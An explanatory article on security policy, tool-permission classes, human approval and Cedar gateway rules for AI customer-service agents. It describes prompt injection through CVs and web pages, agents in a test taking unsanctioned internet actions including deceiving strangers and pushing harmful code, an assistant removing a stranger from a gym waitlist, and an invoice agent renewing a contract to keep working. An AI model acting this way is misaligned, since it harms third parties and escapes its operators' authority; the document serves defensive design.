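# Security policies and anomaly detection for AI agents whose tool use varies

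## Why an agent's tool use cannot be predicted

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with ordinary software. The model reads a request and writes an instruction to use a tool, such as a database lookup. The software carries out the instruction and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next instruction. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer. Companies use these agents for customer service, programming and office administration, where a single instruction can move money or disclose personal data.

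Organisations have long protected their systems with security policies and anomaly detection, which both depend on some prior idea of what a system will do. A security policy sets out who or what may do which things with the organisation's data and equipment. Anomaly detection raises an alarm when activity departs from a baseline, which is a description of normal activity. An agent's behaviour is hard to predict because the agent chooses its tools, their inputs and their order while it is running, and can choose differently when given the same task again.

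### One refund, step by step

An online shop's customer-service agent might have five tools: `lookup_customer` finds a customer's record, `read_order` returns the details of an order, `issue_refund` pays money back, `search_web` queries a search engine, and `send_email` sends a message to any address the agent supplies. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

The software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read: the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message. From this the model generates structured text that names `lookup_customer` and gives the customer's email address as the argument. This is a tool call, a request to run a named function with given arguments. The software recognises the call, runs the function and adds the customer's record to the context. The model reads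 the longer context and calls `read_order` with the number of her latest order. The software adds the result to the context, which shows that she ordered one kettle for £38 and that it was delivered four days ago. The model then calls `issue_refund` for £38, and after that `send_email` with a confirmation. Finally, it writes a closing message instead of a tool call, and the loop stops. The execution from request to finish is a run, and the record of its model outputs, tool calls and results is a trace.

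The shop's code does not fix this order of events. On another run, the agent might search the web for a recall notice before it reads the order, ask for a photograph, refund the postage as well, or send the email before the refund goes through. An agent is non-deterministic if it can act differently on two runs that start from the same request.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial built around a very similar support agent, treats the loop as a chain of states. The state is everything available to the agent at a given moment: the goal, the conversation, stored memory, the tools and the condition of the outside world. The model generates text from this state, the software extracts an action from that text, and the result of the action is added to the state for the next round. A small early difference can therefore change everything after it.

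### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate chance. A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score $z_i$ for each candidate token, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Raising the temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the highest-scoring token. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In a simplified example from Hydari and Iqbal, the support agent can look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question or deny the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent, so more than a third of runs would not take the most likely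 move. That move's probability rises to 87 percent if the temperature is halved and falls to 45 percent if it is doubled. Real systems split a tool's name into several tokens, and two runs diverge at the first token that differs.

This kind of randomness can in principle be removed. The random numbers come from an algorithm that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. At temperature zero, the software skips the random draw and always takes the top-scoring token. Even then, identical requests often get different answers.

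In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

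The cause is rounding. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different size, so the order of addition affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the graphics processor splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. After Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output, especially for reasoning models,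 where a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought.

Making a model's output deterministic slows the software down. In Thinking Machines Lab's trial, a job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a 56 percent fall in throughput when one request in a batch requires determinism, and suggests this is probably why operators mostly keep such modes for debugging and verification. The modes also do not always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested those of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, by comparing the model's raw scores bit by bit when the server handled the same text in different ways, for instance in one piece or in several. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs'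 modes produced mismatches in every category of test. The paper's own engine passed all 5,488 of its comparisons, though it runs slower than the ordinary modes. A mismatch in scores does not always change the output token, so users would notice fewer differences than these tests found. But the failures do mean that a shop that sets the temperature to zero on a commercial service cannot be sure of getting the same output each time.

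No serving program can keep everything else the agent depends on constant, either. If the customer with the kettle also wrote last week, the software may add a note of that conversation to the context, so the model reads a different text even though the visible request is the same. Stock records and web pages change, a lookup may time out one day and work the next, and the supplier may update the model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns operators that prompts which look identical may lead to different actions because of random model behaviour, differences in context and changing inputs. To replay a run exactly, an engineer has to hold all of these fixed, which is why replay from a record is so difficult.

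### Non-deterministic, unpredictable, under-specified

An agent's tool use can be unpredictable in several ways, which need different remedies. The one described so far is non-determinism, in which the agent can act differently on identical input. Given the same kettle message twice, it issues a refund in one run and asks for a photograph in the other.

A fully deterministic agent can still be unpredictable. Suppose the shop fixes the seed, the servers and the database, so that the kettle message always leads to the same four calls. Then another customer writes "kettle broken, refund pls". The agent's response to that message is also fixed, but nobody knows what it is until the agent has run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording by generating five paraphrases of each task instruction and re-running agents built on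 15 models, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it. Many of the models lost accuracy from rewording alone, some far more than others. Surprisingly, most of the same models handled tool timeouts and errors well.

An agent can correctly handle an under-specified task in many ways, so variation in its tool use on such a task is not a fault in the model. "Please sort out my order" could lead to a refund, a replacement or a question about what went wrong, and two experienced clerks might well choose differently. Even a plain refund request leaves open whether the agent should check for a recall notice first.

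Making the model repeatable would remove only the non-determinism that comes from the model, since databases and web pages would still change. The shop still could not predict what the agent would do with a message it had never received, and customers rarely send the same words about the same order on the same day. Several routes would also remain acceptable, so an alarm built around the one route that the frozen agent takes for the kettle message would go off as soon as the next customer phrased things differently.

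### How consistent agents are

Studies measure agents' consistency by comparing either the steps agents take or the outcomes they reach. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) mainly compares steps. Six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each performed 19 office tasks 10 times at temperature 1, producing 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

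Yagubyan's tool-sequence similarity counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tool names into another's, and scales the count so that 1 means identical lists. If one kettle run makes the four calls described above and another adds a web search after the first, the lists differ by one insertion and the longer has five names, so the similarity is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Argument consistency measures how much the inputs that two runs supply at the same step overlap. Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87, and argument consistency averaged 0.69. Argument consistency was 0.52 on deliberately vague tasks, such as helping the user prepare for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 on the others. When two runs diverged, 60 percent of the divergences came within the first two steps.

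Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 arises because the study compares arguments by their position in the sequence. An extra web search near the start shifts every later call by one place, so arguments can count as different even when both runs supplied the same ones. Yagubyan acknowledges this weakness. The study also found that results were correct in 90.2 percent of cases in the half with more consistent tool sequences, compared with 61.2 percent in the other half. Argument consistency had no significant relation to correctness, so the study calls variation in arguments benign. That is plausible for search phrases and date formats, but it does not apply as well to `issue_refund`, where the argument is a sum of money. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer-service tests that Rabanser and colleagues ran.

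Rabanser and colleagues also ran each task five times to test consistency. Their agents mostly used the same kinds of action from run to run but varied more in the order. Outcomes were less consistent. If a share $p$ of a task's runs succeeds, its consistency score is $(2p-1)^2$, which gives 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. All 15 models scored low on this measure, and 24 months of model releases had brought only small gains in reliability overall.

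The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) supplied the standard way to distinguish succeeding once from succeeding every time. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If an agent settles a certain kind of complaint correctly nine times in ten, independently each time, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but the chance that it succeeds all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can run an agent ten times and keep the best result. Pass^k matters more to a shop, because it runs the agent once for each customer and a wrong refund is paid before anyone can compare attempts.

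*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to 507 business tasks, such as changing or refunding part of an order, with 20 attempts per task. Programs checked the final state of the records, so any route counted if it made the right changes and no others. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50 percent of single attempts, and on 47.53 percent of tasks it succeeded all 20 times. For Kimi-K3 the figures were 57.37 and 17.60 percent. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5 percent chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on only about 3 in 10,000 of them. Its reliability therefore varies greatly between tasks, with nearly half completed every time and the rest failed on some or all attempts. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35 percent of the tasks at least once but only 10.93 percent every time. On the nearly four-fifths of tasks in between,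 a single successful test would have told an operator very little about reliability. Because the programs checked only the final records, even a task with 20 successes may have 20 different traces.

### Where ordinary software security falls short

Outsiders can steer an agent's tool use through prompt injection, which is text in something the agent reads that leads it to take actions its user did not ask for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. In the shop, the agent might search for a recall notice and open a page with a hidden line telling support agents to email the customer's details to an outside address. SQL injection, an older attack, inserts commands into a database query, and programmers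 can stop it by marking the input as data that the database will never execute. A language model processes instructions and data as one stream of tokens, with no such boundary between them, and David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

Least privilege limits the damage by giving an agent only the access its current task needs. For the kettle refund, that would be this customer's record, this order, a refund of at most £38 and email to her own address, with no web search. The Australian Signals Directorate gives an example of what can happen without least privilege. A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments while the logs look legitimate.

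For decades, security engineers have applied least privilege to programs whose code exists before anyone runs them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and chooses its permissions, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs each one. An agent in effect writes a new program for every request, from an everyday-language description that may be incomplete, so there is no code to check beforehand. In the paper's example, an agent asked to comment on one issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, needs only to open that issue and write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and by then the agent's context may already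 contain hostile text from the page.

Agents are also hard to trust because conventional security guarantees rely on components that behave the same way every time, such as the processor feature that blocks execution of anything stored in memory reserved for data. Training a model never to send customer records to strangers makes a leak less likely but does not rule it out. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a guard that correctly blocks 99 percent of unauthorised requests leaves an attacker the other 1 percent to exploit. Testing cannot rule out these failures, since an agent with five tools and a free choice of arguments can take far more paths than anyone could try.

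Christodorescu and colleagues and David C both recommend fixed safeguards outside the model that hold whatever text it generates. For tool calls, the natural place for these safeguards is a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. A gateway can stop a £380 refund on a £38 kettle if somebody at the shop has first decided how much the agent may refund, to whom, and who is responsible if the decision is wrong.

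## What a written policy for agents has to say

A written policy records what an organisation's agents may do, for whom, and who is responsible for them. When a shop automates refunds with conventional software, it can base the policy on a fixed procedure: find the order, check the delivery date, pay the money. An AI customer-service agent follows no fixed procedure, so its policy needs a different basis.

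### Limits on effects

Five tools allow 19,530 different sequences of one to six calls, without counting different arguments. Nobody will write them all down, so a policy that lists sequences must either allow or forbid the unlisted ones. If it allows them, the list doesn't restrict the agent. If it forbids them, it blocks sensible sequences, such as looking for a recall notice before reading the order, and staff will spend their time writing exceptions.

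Most of this variety makes no difference to the shop or its customers. They care how much money leaves, whose data goes out, who receives it, and whether anyone can reverse the action. Since the shop cannot list every sequence of steps, its policy has to limit these effects. Thousands of sequences end with the same £38 going back to the same customer, and a limit on the refund applies to all of them, including those that nobody anticipated.

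Sometimes the steps themselves matter, which weakens this argument. For instance, the shop should confirm that a person owns an order before telling her what is in it. The policy can often express such a step as a condition on the effect (no order details to anyone whose identity the shop has not confirmed) and let the agent choose how to meet it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) goes further in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It recommends that agents follow standard operating procedures where the work is process-driven, and notes that fixed workflows suit some tasks better than agents do. Once the organisation has fixed the steps it can, limits on effects apply to the choices left to the agent.

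### Permitted steps with a harmful result

Suppose the shop permits its agent to look up customers, read orders, refund up to £50 at a time and email customers. A customer writes that her parcel seems to have gone to the man next door, who also shops there. The agent looks him up, reads his latest order to see whether the driver swapped two parcels, and emails her an explanation that includes his name, address and purchases. The agent makes these kinds of calls all day and the policy permits every one, but the shop has disclosed one customer's purchases to another.

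A limit on the effect would catch this: an email to a customer may contain only that customer's data. But limits on effects can fail if they apply to each call separately. Suppose `issue_refund` pays the money but times out before confirming, and the agent retries three times with the same result. Each £38 refund is below the £50 limit, but the customer receives £152 for one kettle. The limit has to cover the total refunded on an order across all calls.

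OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes a harder case, in which an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The company may well permit payments of that size to that vendor. But the renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody asked the agent to enter into contracts. The company should add new contracts to its list of limited effects, but the list will still omit other effects that nobody foresaw. The policy therefore also needs to state what the agent is for and require it to pass anything else to a person. Software can check an amount far more easily than a purpose, so day to day the company still relies mainly on limits on amounts and recipients.

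### Capability and authority

An agent's capability is what its tools and credentials let it reach, while its authority is what the organisation meant it to do. OpenAI warns that a working credential or tool connection establishes only capability. To measure the gap, it suggests using the agent's "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision. The shop's agent could currently send the whole customer database to a stranger, because `lookup_customer` returns any record and `send_email` accepts any address. The shop gave the agent this capability by connecting the tools, although it never authorised that use.

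In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that its own test agents had acted in such a gap. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models worked on a cyber-security challenge in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet against real people and organisations. These included deceiving strangers and trying to get harmful code into publicly used software. A maintainer of that software refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

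AISI had given the agents internet access from the start so that they could download tools. The agents therefore did not break out of their test environment when they went online. AISI's staff did not expect them to use the access to approach people, and no instruction prohibited this. The instructions did not state the purpose of the access, and the network controls did not enforce it. A rule that agents may download tools but may not contact anyone or alter anything on the internet would have covered all the actions above, and tighter network controls could have enforced much of it.

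The figure of 10 in 122 can't be taken as a rate for ordinary products. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a configuration error led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the intended scope. Other agents overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed. The rate also varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 2. Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five, while the five remaining models did so in none of their 44. A team that had tested only those five before changing models would have had no warning of this behavior.

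Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the other incident. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that the user had not explicitly approved this action and that the agent could not reverse it. The agency called it specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intent.

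The assistant had the capability to cancel the booking, since the booking system accepted the cancellation. Its authority is less clear. People move up a waiting list when somebody ahead drops out, and the user had not told the assistant which ways of bringing that about were acceptable. A limit on effects that barred it from changing any booking except the user's own would have settled the matter, and might also settle who is legally liable. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* lists the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the booking system as candidates for liability, and reports that much depends on what the user authorised and which risks were reasonably foreseeable. A company in that position would be better off with a written policy that covers both.

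### A policy for the customer-service agent

The first thing the shop needs is a list of the agents it runs. OpenAI recommends an inventory that gives each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add that systems should refuse access to any agent missing from the register, and that staff should periodically compare the register with the agents actually running. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants named individuals or groups to be responsible for what agents do in higher-risk uses. One person is better than a group, because members of a group can each assume that another is watching. The owner also needs the power to change the agent or switch it off. The shop's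 opening clause might read:

> The customer-service agent answers customers' questions about their own orders and refunds orders that arrive damaged, late or not at all. It passes every other request to staff. The head of customer service owns the agent, decides what it may do within this policy, and is accountable for what it does. The IT manager disconnects any agent that is not in the register.

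All three official bodies want each agent to have its own identity. If the shop's agent used an employee's login, nobody could tell afterwards whether the agent or the employee had paid a refund, and the agent would have access to everything the employee can reach. IMDA adds that records should show the capacity in which an agent acted. The shop's agent acts for the customer when it reads an order and for the shop when it issues a refund, since customers have no power to refund themselves. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people cannot give an agent more access than they have themselves, so when the agent acts for a customer, it should see only her orders. If the policy does not separate the two roles, a customer's message can get the agent to use any of the shop's powers.

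Credentials are the keys and tokens an agent uses to prove its identity to other systems, and anyone who steals one can use it until it expires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete and a fresh permission check at every call. In their example, a customer-support agent relies on permissions stored at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component attached to the agent, uses the stored permissions to reach customer accounts, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. OpenAI advises keeping credentials out of the text the model reads, which also prevents a prompt injection from making the model repeat them.

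> The agent signs in under its own identity, never an employee's. For each run, it receives credentials that cover one customer's records and expire when the run ends or after 30 minutes, whichever comes first. The shop's systems check these credentials at every call.

The policy then has to class the tools by how much harm they can do and whether the shop can undo it. IMDA treats tools that only read data as less risky than tools that change it, which is true of the database but not of the customer, because nobody can take back a disclosure. `search_web` looks like a reading tool too, yet every query sends text to an outside company, and every result brings in text that a stranger wrote. The risk also depends on the combination. OpenAI points out that access to sensitive data and a means of sending messages outside together create a path for leaks, even if each is acceptable alone. For the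 shop, the classification might look like this:

| Tool | Effect | Can the shop undo it? | What the agent may do alone | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_customer` | Brings personal data into the context | No, once the data has gone further | Read the record of the customer it is serving | Access to any other record |
| `read_order` | Brings purchase details into the context | No, once the details have gone further | Read that customer's orders | Access to any other order |
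| `search_web` | Sends a query outside and brings in untrusted text | No | Search approved safety and manufacturers' sites, with no personal data in the query | Adding a site to the list |
| `issue_refund` | Moves money | Only if the customer pays it back | Refund up to £50, within the price paid | Any larger refund |
| `send_email` | Sends text outside | No | Write to the customer's address on file, about her own orders | Any other recipient |

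Dayos, a business-software company, uses a scheme of this kind, described in a case study in IMDA's framework. Before an agent took over its internal IT requests, Dayos scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30 percent, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which includes security changes. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate. It also treats every action in the automated group as fully reversible. That seems generous, because if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset does not undo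 what the impostor has already read.

Levels of autonomy follow from the classification. IMDA distinguishes four. A person may approve every action, work alongside the agent and approve the significant steps, approve only critical steps, or merely observe and audit afterwards. Organisations often discuss autonomy as if an agent had a single level, but the shop's agent needs a different one for each kind of action. Staff only observe when it reads the kettle order, and they approve when it wants to refund £380. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners insist that designers or operators decide when approval is necessary, and never the agent itself. The corresponding clause limits effects, including the total effect of many small actions:

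> The agent refunds no more than the customer paid for an order, counting earlier refunds, and pays only to the original card. A member of staff approves any refund above £50. Once refunds reach £3,000 in a day, the agent issues no more until the duty manager has reviewed them. The agent does not change records belonging to anyone except the customer it is serving. If it can meet a request only by breaking one of these limits, it stops and passes the conversation to staff.

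The shop also has to be able to stop the agent quickly. According to Turner, the NCSC wants operators always to be able to "pull the plug", which may mean cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model as well as ending the program. OpenAI warns that credentials a task has already handed to other systems remain valid after the task ends, and that cancelling them does not stop work under way, so a shutdown has to end the task and cancel the credentials. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the unsanctioned actions had been going on for about three days. Stopping the agent in the middle of the day will also leave some customers with a refund but no email, or with an email promising a refund that the shop never paid.

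> Any supervisor may stop the agent without asking permission. The IT manager then cancels its credentials and blocks its connections to the model and the tools. Staff check every refund and email from the unfinished runs and contact the customers concerned. The shop rehearses this twice a year.

Finally, the policy needs to specify what triggers a review of it. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Tools change too, as in OpenAI's example of a read-only connector that gains a write action in an update. OpenAI recommends blocking the new action until the owner has reviewed it. The shop may not know that its supplier has updated the model, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice.

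> The owner reviews this policy every three months, and also before the shop changes the model, adds or updates a tool, or widens any permission. The supplier gives 14 days' notice of a new model version. Until the review is complete, the agent either stays on the old version or loses permission to issue refunds.

The amounts and periods in these clauses are examples and would vary by shop. Copying the clauses into the agent's instructions is worthwhile but does not enforce them. Turner reports that the NCSC warns against relying on prompts alone, partly because software may compress the context during a long task and lose a constraint. The limits on amounts, recipients and records are the easiest of these clauses to turn into machine-readable rules.

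### What official guidance asks for

Government bodies agree on most of these clauses, but they differ on which agents an organisation should run, and some give more detail than others.

| | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NCSC | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Joint guidance of six agencies, May 2026 | Interim advice, August 2026 | Version 1.5, May 2026, updated in June |
| Suitable uses | Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only | As much autonomy as the task needs and the organisation's risk tolerance allows | Any use whose remaining risk the organisation can accept |
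| Human approval | Before high-impact actions, and where errors are costly | Depends on the consequences, with oversight for higher-risk uses | Before high-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions |
| Credentials | Expire when the job is complete | Shortest viable lifetime | Limited to a time or session |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the strictest advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a literal reading, they would advise the shop against using an agent to read customers' records and pay out money. But they also explain at length how to control high-impact actions, which suggests they expect some agents to do riskier work. They also recommend deploying agents gradually, so the shop could begin with an agent that answers questions about delivery times and add small refunds once it has evidence that the controls work.

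The NCSC is most specific about networks. Turner describes a four-level scale from unrestricted network access to no external access, with the model running locally. Where possible, operators should block all connections by default and permit only those on a list. The shop's agent would then use a short list of recall notices and manufacturers' pages instead of a general search engine. It would find less, but an attacker would have far fewer places to plant text for it to read. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice, which the NCSC published on 20 August.

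IMDA's framework is the most helpful on grading risk and dividing responsibility. It includes case studies that show what a finished scheme looks like, though these are largely the companies' own accounts. In one, the accounting firm PwC in Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. The owner of that use is responsible for whether it is appropriate, a technical team builds and monitors the system, a risk team advises on controls, and the people who use the drafts check them. IMDA also acknowledges that current identity systems poorly handle an agent that serves many people with different permissions, as the shop's agent does.

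The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers about agent security, and *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers. Respondents widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adaptation, and they wanted government guidance on implementation, among other things. The centre also planned listening sessions with the financial, health and education sectors, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In February 2026 NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which describes a November conference session on the feedback to that paper and NIST's next steps, puts the number of formal responses at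 over 600.

None of them gives the shop much help in choosing the numbers for its policy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but don't say how large a payment must be to count as high-impact. IMDA gives payments above "a predefined amount" as an example of a step for approval, and leaves the amount to the organisation. It also lists making payments and sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. If the shop required approval for all of these, with no threshold, it would need two approvals to deal with one cracked kettle, one for the payment and one for the message. Leaving the amount open is reasonable, since £50 is trivial to a bank and a day's profit to a market stall, but it means two organisations can follow the same guidance and end up with very different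 controls.

### Approval by habit

Human approval is an attractive control because it does not depend on predicting what the agent will do. A person sees the proposed refund before the money leaves, whatever route the agent took. The AISI incident gives some support for this control, since the maintainer refused the harmful code even though the agent had used fake identities to press for approval. But AISI cautions that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

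Reviewers become less vigilant when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has performed well for some time. Neither the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners nor OpenAI gives measurements of how often people approve agents' requests or what share of bad requests reviewers catch, so an organisation has to measure both for itself. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond.

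The approval rate alone is a poor sign of whether reviewers read the requests. If the shop's agent proposes 100 refunds a day and one is wrong, an attentive reviewer approves 99 percent and a reviewer who clicks without reading approves 100 percent. Over a week, the two would be hard to tell apart. Response times help, since nobody can compare a refund with an order in one second. The shop could also slip in an occasional false request, such as a refund for more than the order cost, to estimate the share of bad requests that reviewers approve.

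The usual reply to the objection is to require approval only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. If 90 of the 100 refunds are for £50 or less and each review takes a minute, the £50 threshold cuts the work from 100 minutes a day to 10. If 1 percent of the small refunds are wrong, the shop loses at most £45 a day on average by paying them unreviewed. It can weigh that loss against the 90 minutes of staff time saved and the closer attention that staff will give the ten large refunds. An organisation can use the same calculation to choose a threshold where official guidance offers none. OpenAI also argues for restraint because controls that obstruct legitimate work push people towards tools with less oversight.

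The calculation assumes that errors are scattered and rare. A prompt injection or a faulty update could make every small refund wrong on the same day, and a dishonest customer who learns of the threshold can claim £49. The daily limit of £3,000 covers these cases because it brings in a person when the total is unusual, even if each refund looks normal. Limits are also easier to set for money than for other actions. A threshold in pounds doesn't work for emails, where one message to the wrong address can do more harm than a hundred refunds, so the email policy depends on the recipient and the content.

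Approval requests also need to give reviewers enough information to judge the action. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear instead of long logs. For high-risk actions, it also recommends that the reviewer justify the decision in writing. OpenAI wants the request to show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A reviewer can easily spot the error in "Refund £380 on an order of £38", but may approve "Allow `issue_refund`?" without checking. Ordinary software should write the description from the call's arguments, because a prompt injection that altered the refund could also alter a description written by the model.

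Even a careful reviewer controls only the action they are shown. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Approving the outgoing message does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or stop the same data from leaving by another permitted path. In the shop, a supervisor might correctly refuse an email containing a customer's address after the agent has put that address into a web search.

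## Rules checked on each tool call

An enforced policy is a set of machine-readable rules that allow or refuse a tool call before it runs. A gateway between the agent and its tools applies these rules. In the kettle case, the model writes a call to `issue_refund` for £38, and the software around the model sends the call to the gateway instead of straight to the payment system. The gateway checks the rules against four facts: the principal (the person or agent making the request), the action (the tool), the resource (the system that receives the call) and the call's arguments. If the rules allow the call, it runs. If they don't, the call doesn't reach the payment system, and the agent receives an error message. The agent can then try something else, such as passing the customer to staff.

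Ordinary code, not the model, decides whether to allow each tool call, so it refuses a £380 refund whether the model proposed it because of a rounding difference, a misread order or a prompt injection. The agent's proposals still vary between runs, but the range of refunds that can go through does not, and the shop knows that range in advance.

*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, recommends placing the checks outside both the agent and the tools. AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. A company with many tools would struggle to audit rules scattered across each tool's code, although checks placed there would also give consistent answers.

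### A refund rule in Cedar

Companies write AgentCore's rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for deciding who may do what. Cedar refuses every call by default. A call goes through only if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. The order of the rules makes no difference. With the shop's £50 limit put into AWS's example, the refund rules would look roughly like this:

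```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 50 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.order_date.offset(duration("90d")) < context.system.now };
```

Here `context.input` holds the arguments of the call, and the condition in the `forbid` rule is true once 90 days have passed since the order date. Three calls show how the rules combine:

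| Proposed refund | `permit` matches? | `forbid` matches? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £38, ordered a week ago | Yes | No | Runs |
| £380, ordered a week ago | No | No | Refused by default |
| £38, ordered 120 days ago | Yes | Yes | Refused, because `forbid` overrides `permit` |

Putting the 90-day limit in a separate `forbid` rule is safer than adding it to the `permit` rule because the limit remains in force when other rules change, as AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* explains. If a manager later adds a rule that permits refunds of up to £200 for long-standing customers, the 90-day limit still applies to those refunds. A `forbid` rule that covers all the agent's calls is also a quick way to stop the agent, because that rule overrides all others.

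The 90-day rule depends on the current time, so identical calls can get different answers on different days. The same call is guaranteed the same answer only at the same moment and under the same rules. These rules cover one call at a time, so catching repeated refunds for the same kettle requires a rule that uses the session's history.

### Signed identity and model-written arguments

The gateway can trust some facts more than others. When a customer signs in, the shop's login system issues a token, a short block of cryptographically signed data that identifies her. The gateway verifies the signature, so nothing the model writes can change who the principal is. Agents can have signed identities too. AWS previewed a service for this at its 2026 conference, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

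The model generates the arguments of a tool call and may get them wrong. A rule can limit the damage by comparing them with the token. For example, the shop could permit `lookup_customer` only when the customer number in the call matches the one in the token. In the case of the missing parcel, this rule would have prevented the agent from looking up the man next door.

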